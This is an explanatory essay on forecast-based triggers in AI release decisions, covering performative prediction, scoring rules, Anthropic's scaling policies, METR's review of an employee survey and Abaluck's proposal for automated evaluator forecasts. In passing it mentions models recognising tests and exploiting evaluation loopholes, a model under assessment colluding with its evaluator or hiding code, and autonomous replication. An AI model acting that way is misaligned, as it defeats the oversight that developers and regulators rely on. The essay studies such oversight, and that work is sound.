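# Forecast-based triggers in AI release and safety decisions, and whether they distort what they measure

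## What a forecast-based trigger is and how feedback arises

A forecast-based trigger is a rule, or a settled practice, under which someone takes a stated action once a forecast or a market price crosses a threshold. Humanitarian agencies already use such triggers. In what the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre calls Forecast-based Financing, an agency, the weather services and the communities at risk agree beforehand which preparations are worth making once an extreme event becomes probable enough. Each preparation has a budget, which the agency releases when the forecast arrives. In artificial intelligence (AI), the action might be delaying a model's release, adding a safeguard or pausing development, and the forecast might concern a cyberattack or a biological disaster.

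Forecasts work well for deciding when to release flood money because the money does not affect the river. Spending it on sandbags changes the damage but not the rainfall upstream, which is what meteorologists forecast. With AI models, the action a forecast prompts is usually meant to prevent the very harm being forecast. A forecast is called performative when acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. A trigger is meant to reduce harm, so this effect is not in itself an objection to using one. It is hard to say, though, when a forecast that people act on no longer gives them the information they need.

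### Forecasts, prices and scores

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a stated event, such as a 10% chance that a certain kind of incident occurs before a certain date. One outcome can hardly refute it, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. With many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is whether about one in ten of the events forecast at 10% happened.

The number may come from a person, a statistical model or a prediction market, where people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a future event. The simplest contract in *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) pays one dollar if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 10 cents, observers can read the price as a probability of 10%. Self-interested trading is supposed to keep the price in line with what traders believe. A trader who believes the chance is 15% expects 15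 cents on average from a contract that costs 10, so they buy, which pushes the price up, while a trader who believes the chance is 4% sells. Reading the price as a probability assumes that traders are indifferent to risk. Wolfers and Zitzewitz note that the price can differ from the probability if the event coincides with a change in how much traders value an extra dollar. This might matter a good deal for a contract on a catastrophe, though it hardly matters for a small bet on an election.

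These markets have a respectable record. In the week before the four US presidential elections from 1988 to 2000, prices on the University of Iowa's market missed the parties' vote shares by an average of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the final Gallup polls. An internal market at Siemens indicated that a software project would miss its deadline while the firm's planning tools still suggested that it could deliver on time. If the managers had responded by adding engineers and then delivered on time, the market would have looked wrong. Public markets are now far larger, with billions of dollars in trades each month, mostly on sport and other entertainment. Only a small share of this trading is on AI. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) found dozens of AI markets with 25 million dollars in trading, and concluded that their quality was too low to be useful for decisions.

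To reward forecasters, or merely to compare them, one needs a scoring rule, a formula that sets the forecast against the outcome. The best known goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. His worry was a practical one: forecasters were studying the scoring system instead of the weather, and putting down something other than what they thought would happen. For events that either occur or do not, the usual form of his score is

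$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-x_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. (Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and comes out twice as large.)

Take ten events, each forecast at 10%, of which one occurs. The nine that did not occur contribute $0.1^2=0.01$ each and the one that did contributes $0.9^2=0.81$, so the average is 0.09. A forecaster who had said 0% every time would have scored 0.10, and one who had said 30% every time, 0.13. This is no accident of the numbers chosen. If a forecaster believes that the probability is $q$ and reports $p$, the expected score is

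$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only if $p=q$. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting honestly, and a rule with this property is called proper. The proof assumes that $q$ does not depend on the forecaster's choice of $p$. This held for Brier's colleagues, who were forecasting precipitation over six-hour periods, because their forecasts did not affect the weather. If a report of 40% leads someone to remove the danger and a report of 10% does not, $q$ depends on $p$, and the proof no longer applies.

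### Why act before a capability is shown

The main alternative is a capability trigger, a rule that acts on what a model has demonstrably done. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy long worked roughly this way. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that before the 2026 rewrite, the policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Capability triggers have a large advantage here because a test result concerns the present. If a model wrote working attack code on Tuesday, a decision on Wednesday to delay its release does not make that result wrong.

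The argument for forecasts is that they allow earlier action. The economist Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, objects to relying on demonstrated capabilities, which may be poor proxies for danger or may appear only after a dangerous change in some capability that nobody was measuring. Testing has also become less dependable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. They say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

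Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) addresses the same dilemma. It rules out waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe, though it acknowledges that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire. It also gives what is probably the best reason for patience, which is that AI progress does not usually come in large jumps when inputs grow steadily, so a developer can put off addressing some risks until there is more evidence about the capabilities behind them.

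How much a forecast adds depends largely on that last claim. If capabilities increase gradually and tests detect the increase early, a capability trigger set with some margin gives enough warning and avoids most of the feedback. If capabilities can appear between tests, or if models can hide them, only a forecast leaves time to act. The two kinds of trigger are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Bengio and colleagues mention several companies that released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies acted on a test, but they were responding to a possibility rather than a measured capability.

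### The loop

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and a panel of forecasters estimates the probability that someone uses it for a serious cyberattack within a year. The developer has promised to delay the release and add safeguards if their estimate exceeds 20%. The numbers are invented. Feedback arises in four steps.

1. The forecasters publish a forecast. They think an attack has a 40% chance if the release goes ahead as planned, and they report 40%.
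2. The decision-maker acts. Since 40% is above the threshold, the developer delays the release and adds the safeguards.
3. The action changes the risk. With the safeguards in place the probability of an attack is 5%.
4. Forecasters who foresee the action adjust what they report. The next time a similar model comes up, they know the rule. The question put to them is whether an attack will happen, and with a delay on the way the accurate answer looks more like 5% than 40%.

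A published forecast of 5% is below the threshold, so the developer sees no reason to delay, and the risk returns to 40%. Whether any forecast could still be true after it is published depends on how abruptly the decision-maker responds to it, and the question can be settled mathematically.

In *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, the philosophers King and Mertens (2023) set three conditions for a self-fulfilling prophecy: someone treats the prediction as credible, someone uses it, and the thing predicted is sensitive to that use. Feedback from a trigger needs all three, so a threshold that the developer is known to ignore produces none. King and Mertens also separate two kinds of sensitivity. Using a prediction may change the thing itself, or it may change only how people measure it. Their example is software that predicts where crime will occur. Extra patrols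 in a predicted hotspot may scare offenders away, which defeats the prediction. They may also record more of the same behaviour as before, which seems to confirm it. Similarly, a developer that responds to a warning about its model with closer monitoring could log more incidents simply because more people are looking.

### From Morgenstern to performative prediction

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting possible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey *Performative Prediction*, he reasoned that a forecast published with authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome and so invalidates the forecast. He thought this set social events apart from natural ones.

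In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave a formal reply. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. All three showed that a public prediction can still be correct after people have reacted to it, which makes it a self-consistent forecast. Their result holds if the outcome responds to the prediction without sudden jumps, but a trigger with a sharp threshold introduces one.

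A later example from central banking comes close to a forecast-based trigger. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, examined what happens if a central bank sets policy based on the private sector's inflation forecasts. They found that economies with such rules are particularly prone to indeterminacy, where more than one set of expectations would be consistent with what follows. They concluded that private forecasts may well contain useful information, but that the bank must ultimately rely on an explicit model of the economy.

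*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced the word "performative" to machine learning for predictions that influence the outcome they aim to predict. In its opening example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. That forecast is self-fulfilling, whereas traffic forecasts tend to be self-defeating, because drivers who hear that a road is clear fill it. A trigger meant to prevent harm is also self-defeating in this sense, since heeding the warning makes the predicted harm less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that when predictions affect outcomes, one can predict well either by learning how the world is or by steering it towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

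### What counts as distortion

Morgenstern objected that the forecast becomes false. That may not be a problem for someone who runs a trigger, and it helps to distinguish three things that can all follow from the same warning.

In one case, the trigger averts a harm as intended. Forecasters put the probability of an attack at 40%, the developer delays the release, the probability drops to 5%, and no attack takes place. Abaluck says of his own proposal that if AI companies respond to a forecast-based rule by behaving more cautiously, that is "precisely the intended response".

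Another is a forecast that looks wrong because people acted on it. Over a long run of such cases, attacks would follow about 5% of the warnings issued at 40%. By the formula above, the forecasters who gave those warnings would average a Brier score of $(0.40-0.05)^2+0.05\times0.95=0.17$, while a rival who had said 5% throughout would average about 0.05. The rival would score much better, even though the 40% correctly stated the risk of harm if nobody takes protective action, which was the figure the developer needed. King and Mertens describe the reverse problem in self-fulfilling prophecies, where a prediction that comes true hides the mistakes behind it. In Forecast-based Financing, if the flood does not come, the agency knows that it "acted in vain", a possibility it accepted in advance. But a developer that delayed a model and then saw no attack cannot tell from that alone whether the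 delay prevented one or was needless.

For the purposes of a trigger, a forecast is distorted only when it no longer informs the decision. Suppose one model has an underlying risk of 40%, which a delay would cut to 5%, and another has a risk of 5% without any delay. Forecasters who expect the developer to delay the dangerous model, and who report what they think will actually happen, give 5% for both. The developer needs to treat the two models differently but can't tell them apart from the forecasts. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott found this problem in financial markets in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*. When company directors or bank supervisors use market prices to decide whether to step in, prices adjust to reflect that use and may reveal less.

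Forecasters who lose money or standing whenever a warning is heeded and the harm doesn't occur have a reason to report 5% next time instead of warning again. But forecasts can also change a lot without losing information. If a delay would cut the dangerous model's risk only to 15%, forecasters who allow for the delay will report 15% for that model and 5% for the safe one. Both are below the old threshold of 20%, but a developer who understands what the forecasters are doing can lower the threshold to 10% and will then delay only the dangerous model.

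## Where forecasts enter AI release decisions, in practice and in proposals

The strength of this feedback depends on how closely a developer or regulator ties the decision to the forecast. A rule can fix both the threshold and the action in advance, leaving no discretion once the forecast comes in. Or a company can ask for a forecast and then do what it thinks best. Anthropic has mostly treated forecasts as advice, as outsiders can see from the nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy it has published since September 2023. Abaluck proposes a binding rule. He also says that the safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework call for forward-looking risk estimates before deployment.

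### The 30% estimates of 2024

Williams and Freund recount that in its first policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. To detect dangerous capabilities early, it defined "red lines", capabilities too risky to store or release under its existing security, and built easier "yellow line" tests that a model should pass before it reached a red line. If a model passed one of these tests, the company had to pause until it had either stronger safeguards or a better test showing that the model was still below the red line. Anthropic also wanted a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with algorithmic improvements.

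In 2024 Anthropic ran such tests on its Claude 3 models. A test result can go out of date even if no one trains a new model, because people keep finding better prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods for existing models (known as elicitation). So Anthropic's staff informally estimated what another three months of better elicitation might do. They gave the model a 30% chance of passing the yellow line for autonomous replication (roughly, the ability to copy itself and keep itself running), 30% for at least one yellow line for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5% for cyberattacks.

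A reader then asked what percentage, if any, Anthropic would treat as equivalent to having already crossed a line. Without an answer, nobody could tell how the 30% would affect the company's plans. A threshold of 25% would have required one pause over autonomy and another over weapons, while a threshold of 40% would have required neither. With no threshold, the staff could decide after seeing the number. The reader wanted forecasts to count because a thief would have months to work on a stolen model. Under the policy, Anthropic was supposed to test models with something close to its best elicitation, so as not to underestimate what a thief could get out of them. If better techniques were probably on the way, it seemed reasonable to count some of the improvement now, with a larger discount for techniques that were further off.

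An Anthropic employee who had contributed to the estimates replied that it was reasonable to keep going more or less regardless of the probability. The employee argued that the yellow lines already had a margin built in, and that a pause would interrupt other projects and reassign people who could be preparing safeguards or better tests. If the team found a technique likely to push a model over a line, it would rerun the tests early. The employee also thought readers were taking the 30% too seriously, since part of it reflected uncertainty about what the next round of tests would look like. Anthropic used the estimates to decide which research to do first, and the employee wrote that tying a pause to them "would risk some pretty nasty epistemic distortions".

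The employee did not specify the distortions, but one may have been an incentive to lower estimates, since a pause would have disrupted the forecasters' own work. With a threshold of 25%, someone who privately thought 30% would have had a reason to write 20%.

The appeal to a built-in margin is the better argument, though the margin also depended on forecasting. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) concedes that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and had relied instead on observation and "rough predictions". It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, and added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. So the company was already depending on a prediction, with no percentage attached, that no model would get from the test threshold to real danger before the next round of testing.

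By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required "informal forecasts" of how much a model's results would improve with further training and elicitation before the next full round of tests. In a footnote, the company said it aimed to improve these forecasts until people could rely on them for judgments about risk.

The standard for the whole assessment mattered more. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible techniques, and leave a safety margin for the months after testing, when someone might fine-tune or steal the model. If it could not show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold and upgrade its safeguards. This comes close to a forecast-based trigger that fires when the company can't forecast safety with enough confidence. However, the standard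 didn't specify a probability, so nobody outside the company could check whether "unlikely" ruled out a 30% chance.

### Expectations in the 2026 policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to meet its safety standards regardless of what other developers did. It argued that the world might end up less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published the same day in a personal capacity, predicted that some people would be upset about the move away from "hard commitments" and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

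Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, allows an expectation to trigger its threshold for automated AI research, though it sets no probability cutoff for any forecast. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company will also treat the threshold as crossed if it comes to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress, as long as automation is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

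Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly increase in effective computing power. If developers ordinarily use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the effective increase is $3\times3=9$ times. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an increase of $9^2=81$ times. To decide whether the rate has doubled, Anthropic compares actual progress with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to research, and with the rate it would have expected without AI's help. Nobody can observe that second rate, so even the "observed" branch of the rule contains an estimate.

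Anthropic has found this threshold hard to define. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one, which could mean either doubled progress or doubled productivity among researchers. In April the company clarified that it meant progress. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if the overall rate of progress was constant or falling, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. A forecast made in March that the threshold would be crossed within a year could by August have been right under one wording and wrong under another. Revising a flawed definition is sensible, but it makes the record of past forecasts hard to use.

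Once Anthropic decides that a model has crossed the threshold, whether it must delay anything depends on a second set of expectations. It promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic makes a similar promise to delay if every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can argue strongly that its own risks are contained. In that case, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

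These are the closest things to a forecast-based trigger in the policy, although Anthropic mostly has to forecast its rivals' progress, and much less the harm its own model might do. Uncertainty can now free Anthropic from a commitment, whereas under the 2025 version the company had to add safeguards if it could not rule out a danger. The promise to delay does not apply if Anthropic can't tell whether a rival is close behind, and the company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but that is left to its judgment, and the policy gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final say.

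### A survey of sixteen employees

In early 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Most of the company's autonomy tests were now too easy for the model, and Anthropic admitted that ruling out that it had reached this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In the crucial survey question, employees had to forecast whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

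In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, found that the lowest probability employees could choose in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. The 30% that had prompted a reader's question in 2024 would also have fallen into this lowest category. In practice the survey used a threshold of 50%, which is high for an event that was supposed to trigger stronger safeguards. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

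Five of the sixteen did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to play down the risk in a conversation than on a form, though the summaries it received gave it no reason to think the pressure had been strong. Even if every conversation was fair, the procedure was flawed, because Anthropic didn't go back to the people who chose the lowest option, some of whom may also have misread the question. Correcting mistakes only among the alarming answers tends to make the total more reassuring. In its original review, METR (2026) also objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

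The survey was less exposed to feedback than the cyberattack forecast in the developer's loop. Whether Opus 4.6 can do a junior researcher's job does not depend on how well Anthropic guards it, so acting on the forecast would not have made it wrong. But employees' answers can still depend on what they expect to follow, and Anthropic named the safety level in the survey's title and described the survey in its first line as "one of our main inputs" on whether that level applied. METR thought it plausible that this wording nudged people towards ruling the level out, but classed it as a minor issue and the coarse answer options as a significant one. That ranking seems right, because nobody has shown that the wording changed any answers, whereas the coarse options lost information whatever the employees believed.

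METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from this model automating research was very low. It based this conclusion on its own tests and on the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field of research in the months after its release. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

The next risk report, in August 2026, was less reassuring. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026* that substantial numbers of engineers were starting to think the company could fully replace junior employees within several months. Anthropic also had a new test, CoBench, which measures how many of its own past technical problems a model can trace to their root cause. An internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, and the company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about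 85%. Anthropic concluded that progress had not doubled, but SiliconANGLE quotes it as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. It also described the doubling as a possible early warning of a far larger danger, an effective increase of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year.

Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic has no plan to release Model 2. There is little evidence that a forecast held back the release. Mowshowitz could only guess at the motive, suggesting that the model might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up competitors. Anthropic's overall risk assessment would not settle the question either. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but Mowshowitz doubts that these words have strict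 definitions, and a scoring rule cannot be applied to them.

Mowshowitz has come to take such policies seriously but not literally. He would expect a developer to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and to act anyway if a model was technically below it but obviously dangerous. He thinks the company's recent release decisions were good, but he would still prefer it to honour thresholds that seem wrong at the time, because people in a hurry to release something are good at finding reasons why a rule should not apply.

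### Abaluck's automatic pause

Abaluck would take most of this discretion away from developers. Under his proposal, a government agency or an outside body under contract to one would build a set of forecasting systems, which he calls evaluators, on top of frontier models. The evaluators would have read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each would independently estimate the probability of particular disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming the developer carries on as planned. The disasters might include a biological catastrophe or an AI system that repeatedly improves itself. Developers above a certain size or capability would need permission for any training run or deployment whose forecast risk was above a set level.

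If the headline probability crossed the threshold, the regulator would pause frontier development and there would be an extensive audit. Work could resume once the forecast risk, conditional on resumption, had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

The words "given resumption" matter because a pause in development would by itself lower an ordinary forecast of disaster. A regulator who took that drop as permission to restart would bring the danger back. A forecast of what would happen if work resumed should stay high until someone has made the model safer or learned that it was safer than it looked. Conditional forecasts also help before a pause. In the earlier cyberattack example, an evaluator who is asked about the release as planned can answer 40% even if certain that the regulator will step in.

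Abaluck acknowledges that regulators would ideally want to know how each measure they could take would change the risk. He settles for conditional forecasts because those effects would depend heavily on the details of each measure. He thinks conditional forecasts can indicate that some action is needed, but not which one.

#### Setting the threshold

Abaluck leaves the choice of numerical thresholds to a separate analysis. His example of a risk that would clearly be too high is a chance above 10% of an extinction event within a year, which he says would make immediate action necessary. He adds that even a modest risk of extinction could justify a shutdown.

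A threshold would have to differ between time horizons. If a 10% yearly risk were spread evenly over the year, the risk over $m$ months would be

$$1-(1-0.10)^{m/12},$$

which comes to about 0.9% for one month, 2.6% for three and 5.1% for six. A regulator who applied the 10% figure to the one-month forecast would tolerate a danger more than ten times as intense.

The regulator also has to combine several risks into one headline number. Abaluck wants the rule fixed in advance, and suggests that it might use the largest single risk. Anthropic's estimates from 2024 illustrate how much this choice matters. The largest was 30%, and that would be the headline. The chance of crossing at least one line was probably higher. If the three risks were independent, it would be

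$$1-(0.70\times0.70\times0.95)\approx53\%.$$

The chance that the model crosses at least one line could be as low as 30% if the same improvements in elicitation tended to push a model over all the lines together, or as high as 65% if the crossings never coincided. With a threshold of 50%, the model would pass under the maximum rule but fail under the independence rule, given the same forecasts. The maximum rule is simple and avoids arguments about how the risks are related, but it becomes less cautious as the regulator adds more kinds of danger.

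#### What the evaluators would forecast

Abaluck wants every forecast to be as precise as a contract on the prediction markets Polymarket or Kalshi, because vague questions would make all of this useless. He lists five things each forecast must specify and works through an example involving a future OpenAI model.

| Part of the forecast | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI deploys GPT-7 with general access for software developers before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
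| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least 1 million people |
| Deadline | June 1, 2029 |
| Place and population | Anywhere in the world; human deaths |
| Role of the model | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

Abaluck uses "enhanced safeguards" to mean measures such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, checking the identity of customers who ask about high-risk biology, and restricting access by tiers. The condition is well chosen because the forecast lapses if it persuades OpenAI to add these safeguards. Nobody can then hold the absence of a disaster against the evaluators. The last part of the specification will be harder to judge, because after a biological disaster investigators might need years to establish how the perpetrators had used a model, and they might never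 agree on whether its help was substantial.

Since the evaluators would see every developer's secrets, Abaluck wants to run them in secure environments with no outgoing network connection. They would release only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. He would also use evaluator models of different origins and not tell developers which ones the regulator had chosen, because a model under assessment might otherwise collude with its evaluator. Developers who concealed information would face penalties, possibly including the loss of permission to train models. He concedes that no one can entirely prevent a frontier model from hiding code from the evaluators, and says they should allow for this in their forecasts.

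### How well AI systems forecast

The proposal depends on AI systems forecasting well enough to justify a pause. Abaluck's evidence, which runs to June 2026, comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024 to compare forecasts by language models and people. When both groups answered the same questions in July 2024, superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy, did better than the models. Abaluck finds that the models have improved since then. The best now appear comparable to the median public participant but still fall short of superforecasters.

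If one picks the best of many models after seeing the results, some of its success will be luck. To avoid overrating the models, Abaluck also chose a model for each round using only its earlier results, and compared the models chosen this way in 2025–26 with the best ones from 2024. The later models did better, and a difference at least this large would be unlikely if nothing had really changed (p = 0.013).

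The comparison with people is shakier. ForecastBench has human forecasts only for the July 2024 questions, so Abaluck linked the two periods through models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was tested throughout the early period and GPT-4.1 throughout the later one. In the six rounds where they overlapped, GPT-4.1's Brier score was about 0.015 better on average, and he used this difference to put both periods on one scale. He describes the difference as stable, but the largest deviation in a single round was 0.026, larger than the difference itself. The claim that models now match the median public forecaster depends on this link, because people and the newest models didn't answer the same questions.

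An evaluator could also rank near the top on average score and still be poor at distinguishing small risks from very small ones. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and an evaluator reports 1%. The error adds only $0.09^2=0.0081$ to the expected Brier score, about half the average difference between GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such an error would completely change a regulator's decision, but on a benchmark with many ordinary questions, better forecasts on those questions would easily offset it.

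Abaluck proposes further tests, beyond the benchmark, that evaluators would have to pass before anyone trusted them to forecast catastrophic risks. They would forecast things that happen more often and resolve sooner, such as the release dates of major models, the scores of unreleased models on future benchmarks, or security incidents short of a disaster. They could also forecast how much a model can speed up the training of other models. Given code that trains a small neural network, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. Abaluck asks whether evaluators could have predicted such a jump.

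The important comparison would be with superforecasters and prediction markets on the same questions. The evaluators would have inside information, which might more than make up for weaker judgment. A mediocre forecaster who can read the training logs may well beat an excellent one who can't, at least on questions about next month's model, but it is less clear that the logs would help predict whether a terrorist group will try to use it. Until the evaluators match superforecasters, Abaluck would supplement them with less frequent human forecasts. He thinks superforecasters who use the models' output may do better than either alone for now.

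### Paying for better markets

Abaluck would also give the evaluators prices from prediction markets. Those prices are of little use for now because, as Asterisk found, AI contracts are thinly traded. To increase trading, the economists Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) propose in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* that AI developers, large technology companies and philanthropists fund active markets in questions such as how many people will work in a given occupation in one, two or five years. They would add contracts on AI capabilities, including benchmark scores. If traders expected capabilities to rise quickly but employment to hardly change, the two sets of prices together would show how slowly traders thought businesses would adopt the technology.

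Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh explain why such markets have not formed by themselves. People trade to profit from what they know or to insure against a loss, and few firms have so far tried to insure against AI's effects on the labour market. Money in a five-year contract also earns no interest unless the platform pays it, which deters well-informed traders. With few traders, prices are noisy and large orders move the price against the people placing them, so new traders stay away.

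A sponsor can break this circle by taking both sides of the contract, at the risk of losing money. It can also pay others to post offers to buy and sell, which the authors consider more natural. Traders would still be betting their own money, unlike economists who are paid to answer a survey. The authors don't know how large the subsidy would have to be. One reader, writing as a trader, warned that a few big sponsors with similar views could produce a price that implies confidence but contains no new information.

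These markets would be advisory. They are intended for students, firms and policymakers, and the proposal does not call for a price to stop a release. Abaluck likewise treats market prices as one input to the evaluators' forecasts. He also likes the idea of markets inside AI companies, where employees would receive money that they had to use for trading.

Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh give four tests for a workable contract, which are also useful outside the labour market. People must be able to check the outcome objectively. Someone must keep publishing the underlying data, measured in the same way, for as long as the contract runs. The quantity should be too large for a trader to move, and enough people must care about the question to trade on it. Official US employment figures for a large occupation pass the first three tests easily. Their example of a bad contract is whether AI will have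 caused sales of Cheerios to double by 2030, which fails because no one can observe what caused the increase.

Abaluck's biological contract has the same weakness. Officials could count a million deaths, but the contract pays out only if GPT-7 contributed substantially, so traders would be betting partly on the verdict of an inquiry. Dropping that clause would make the outcome easy to check, but the price would then also reflect disasters that involved other AI systems and not GPT-7. Some of the events he suggests for testing the evaluators are under a company's control. A company can move its own release date or stop publishing a benchmark result, and the three economists reject data that depends on one company's voluntary disclosure. This problem is less serious when checking whether an evaluator forecasts well than in a market with large sums at stake. Still, the contracts that pass all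 the tests most easily concern broad economic quantities, which reveal little about whether a particular model is safe to release.

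## When acting on a forecast makes it wrong

Even a skilled forecaster with a precise question may have no correct answer to give once someone acts on the forecast. In the simplest case there is one public forecast $p$ of the probability of harm, and everybody knows how the developer will respond to it. Write $f(p)$ for the probability of harm after that response. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after the response, so that

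$$p=f(p).$$

Such a value is called a fixed point of $f$. If nobody reacts to forecasts, $f$ is constant and its only fixed point is the risk itself.

### A threshold with no correct forecast

Suppose the risk of harm is 20% if the developer releases a model and 2% if it delays, and the developer delays whenever the forecast is above 10%. Then

$$f(p)=\begin{cases}20\% & \text{if } p\le 10\%,\\ 2\% & \text{if } p>10\%.\end{cases}$$

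A forecast of 20% causes a delay, which lowers the risk to 2%, while a forecast of 2% lets the release go ahead, which makes the risk 20%. Forecasts in between are also wrong, since 10% lets the release go ahead at a risk of 20% and 11% causes a delay that lowers the risk to 2%. Even forecasters who know both risks and the rule exactly have no correct number to publish.

To see when this happens, let $r$ be the risk with release, $d$ the lower risk with delay, and $t$ the threshold. Forecasts up to $t$ lead to release, so the only one that could be correct is $r$, and that requires $r\le t$. Forecasts above $t$ lead to delay, so the only candidate is $d$, which requires $d>t$. Both candidates fail exactly when

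$$d\le t<r,$$

that is, when the threshold lies between the two risks. A model with a release risk of 8% causes no difficulty, because 8% is correct and the developer releases it. Nor does a model with a risk of 60% if released and 15% if delayed, because a forecast of 15% causes a delay and is then correct. The trouble arises only where a delay would turn an unacceptable risk into an acceptable one, which is the situation triggers are meant for.

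A developer that often breaks its promise is easier to forecast. If it honours the rule only 40% of the time, a forecast above the threshold leads to a risk of $0.4\times2\%+0.6\times20\%=12.8\%$, so a forecast of 12.8% is correct. If it keeps its promise at least five-ninths of the time, no correct forecast exists.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) defines a correct forecast in the same way and proves that one may not exist. In its Covid-19 example, a forecast of many cases leads officials to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. Boeken's lecture on the work, *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (2026), gives a version in which the risk is 80% without intervention and 25% with it, and the threshold for intervening is 50%. As in the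 release example, the threshold lies between the two risks, so every forecast is wrong.

If a developer asked a panel for "the probability of harm", some forecasters would report 20%, assuming the model is released, and others would report 2%, because they expect a delay. If the panel splits evenly, the average is 11% and the developer delays the release. If 60% of the panel report 2%, the average is 9.2% and the developer releases the model. The decision would depend on how the forecasters read the question, even though they all agree about the danger.

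### Forecasts that make themselves true

The response can also raise the risk, which was Anthropic's worry about pausing alone. Suppose the risk is 5% if a developer releases its model and 15% if it delays, because a less careful rival takes the lead. With the threshold again at 10%, the developer releases after a forecast of 5% and delays after a forecast of 15%, and either forecast is correct. Two forecasts are self-fulfilling whenever $r\le t<d$, and forecasters who always chose the higher one would be perfectly calibrated.

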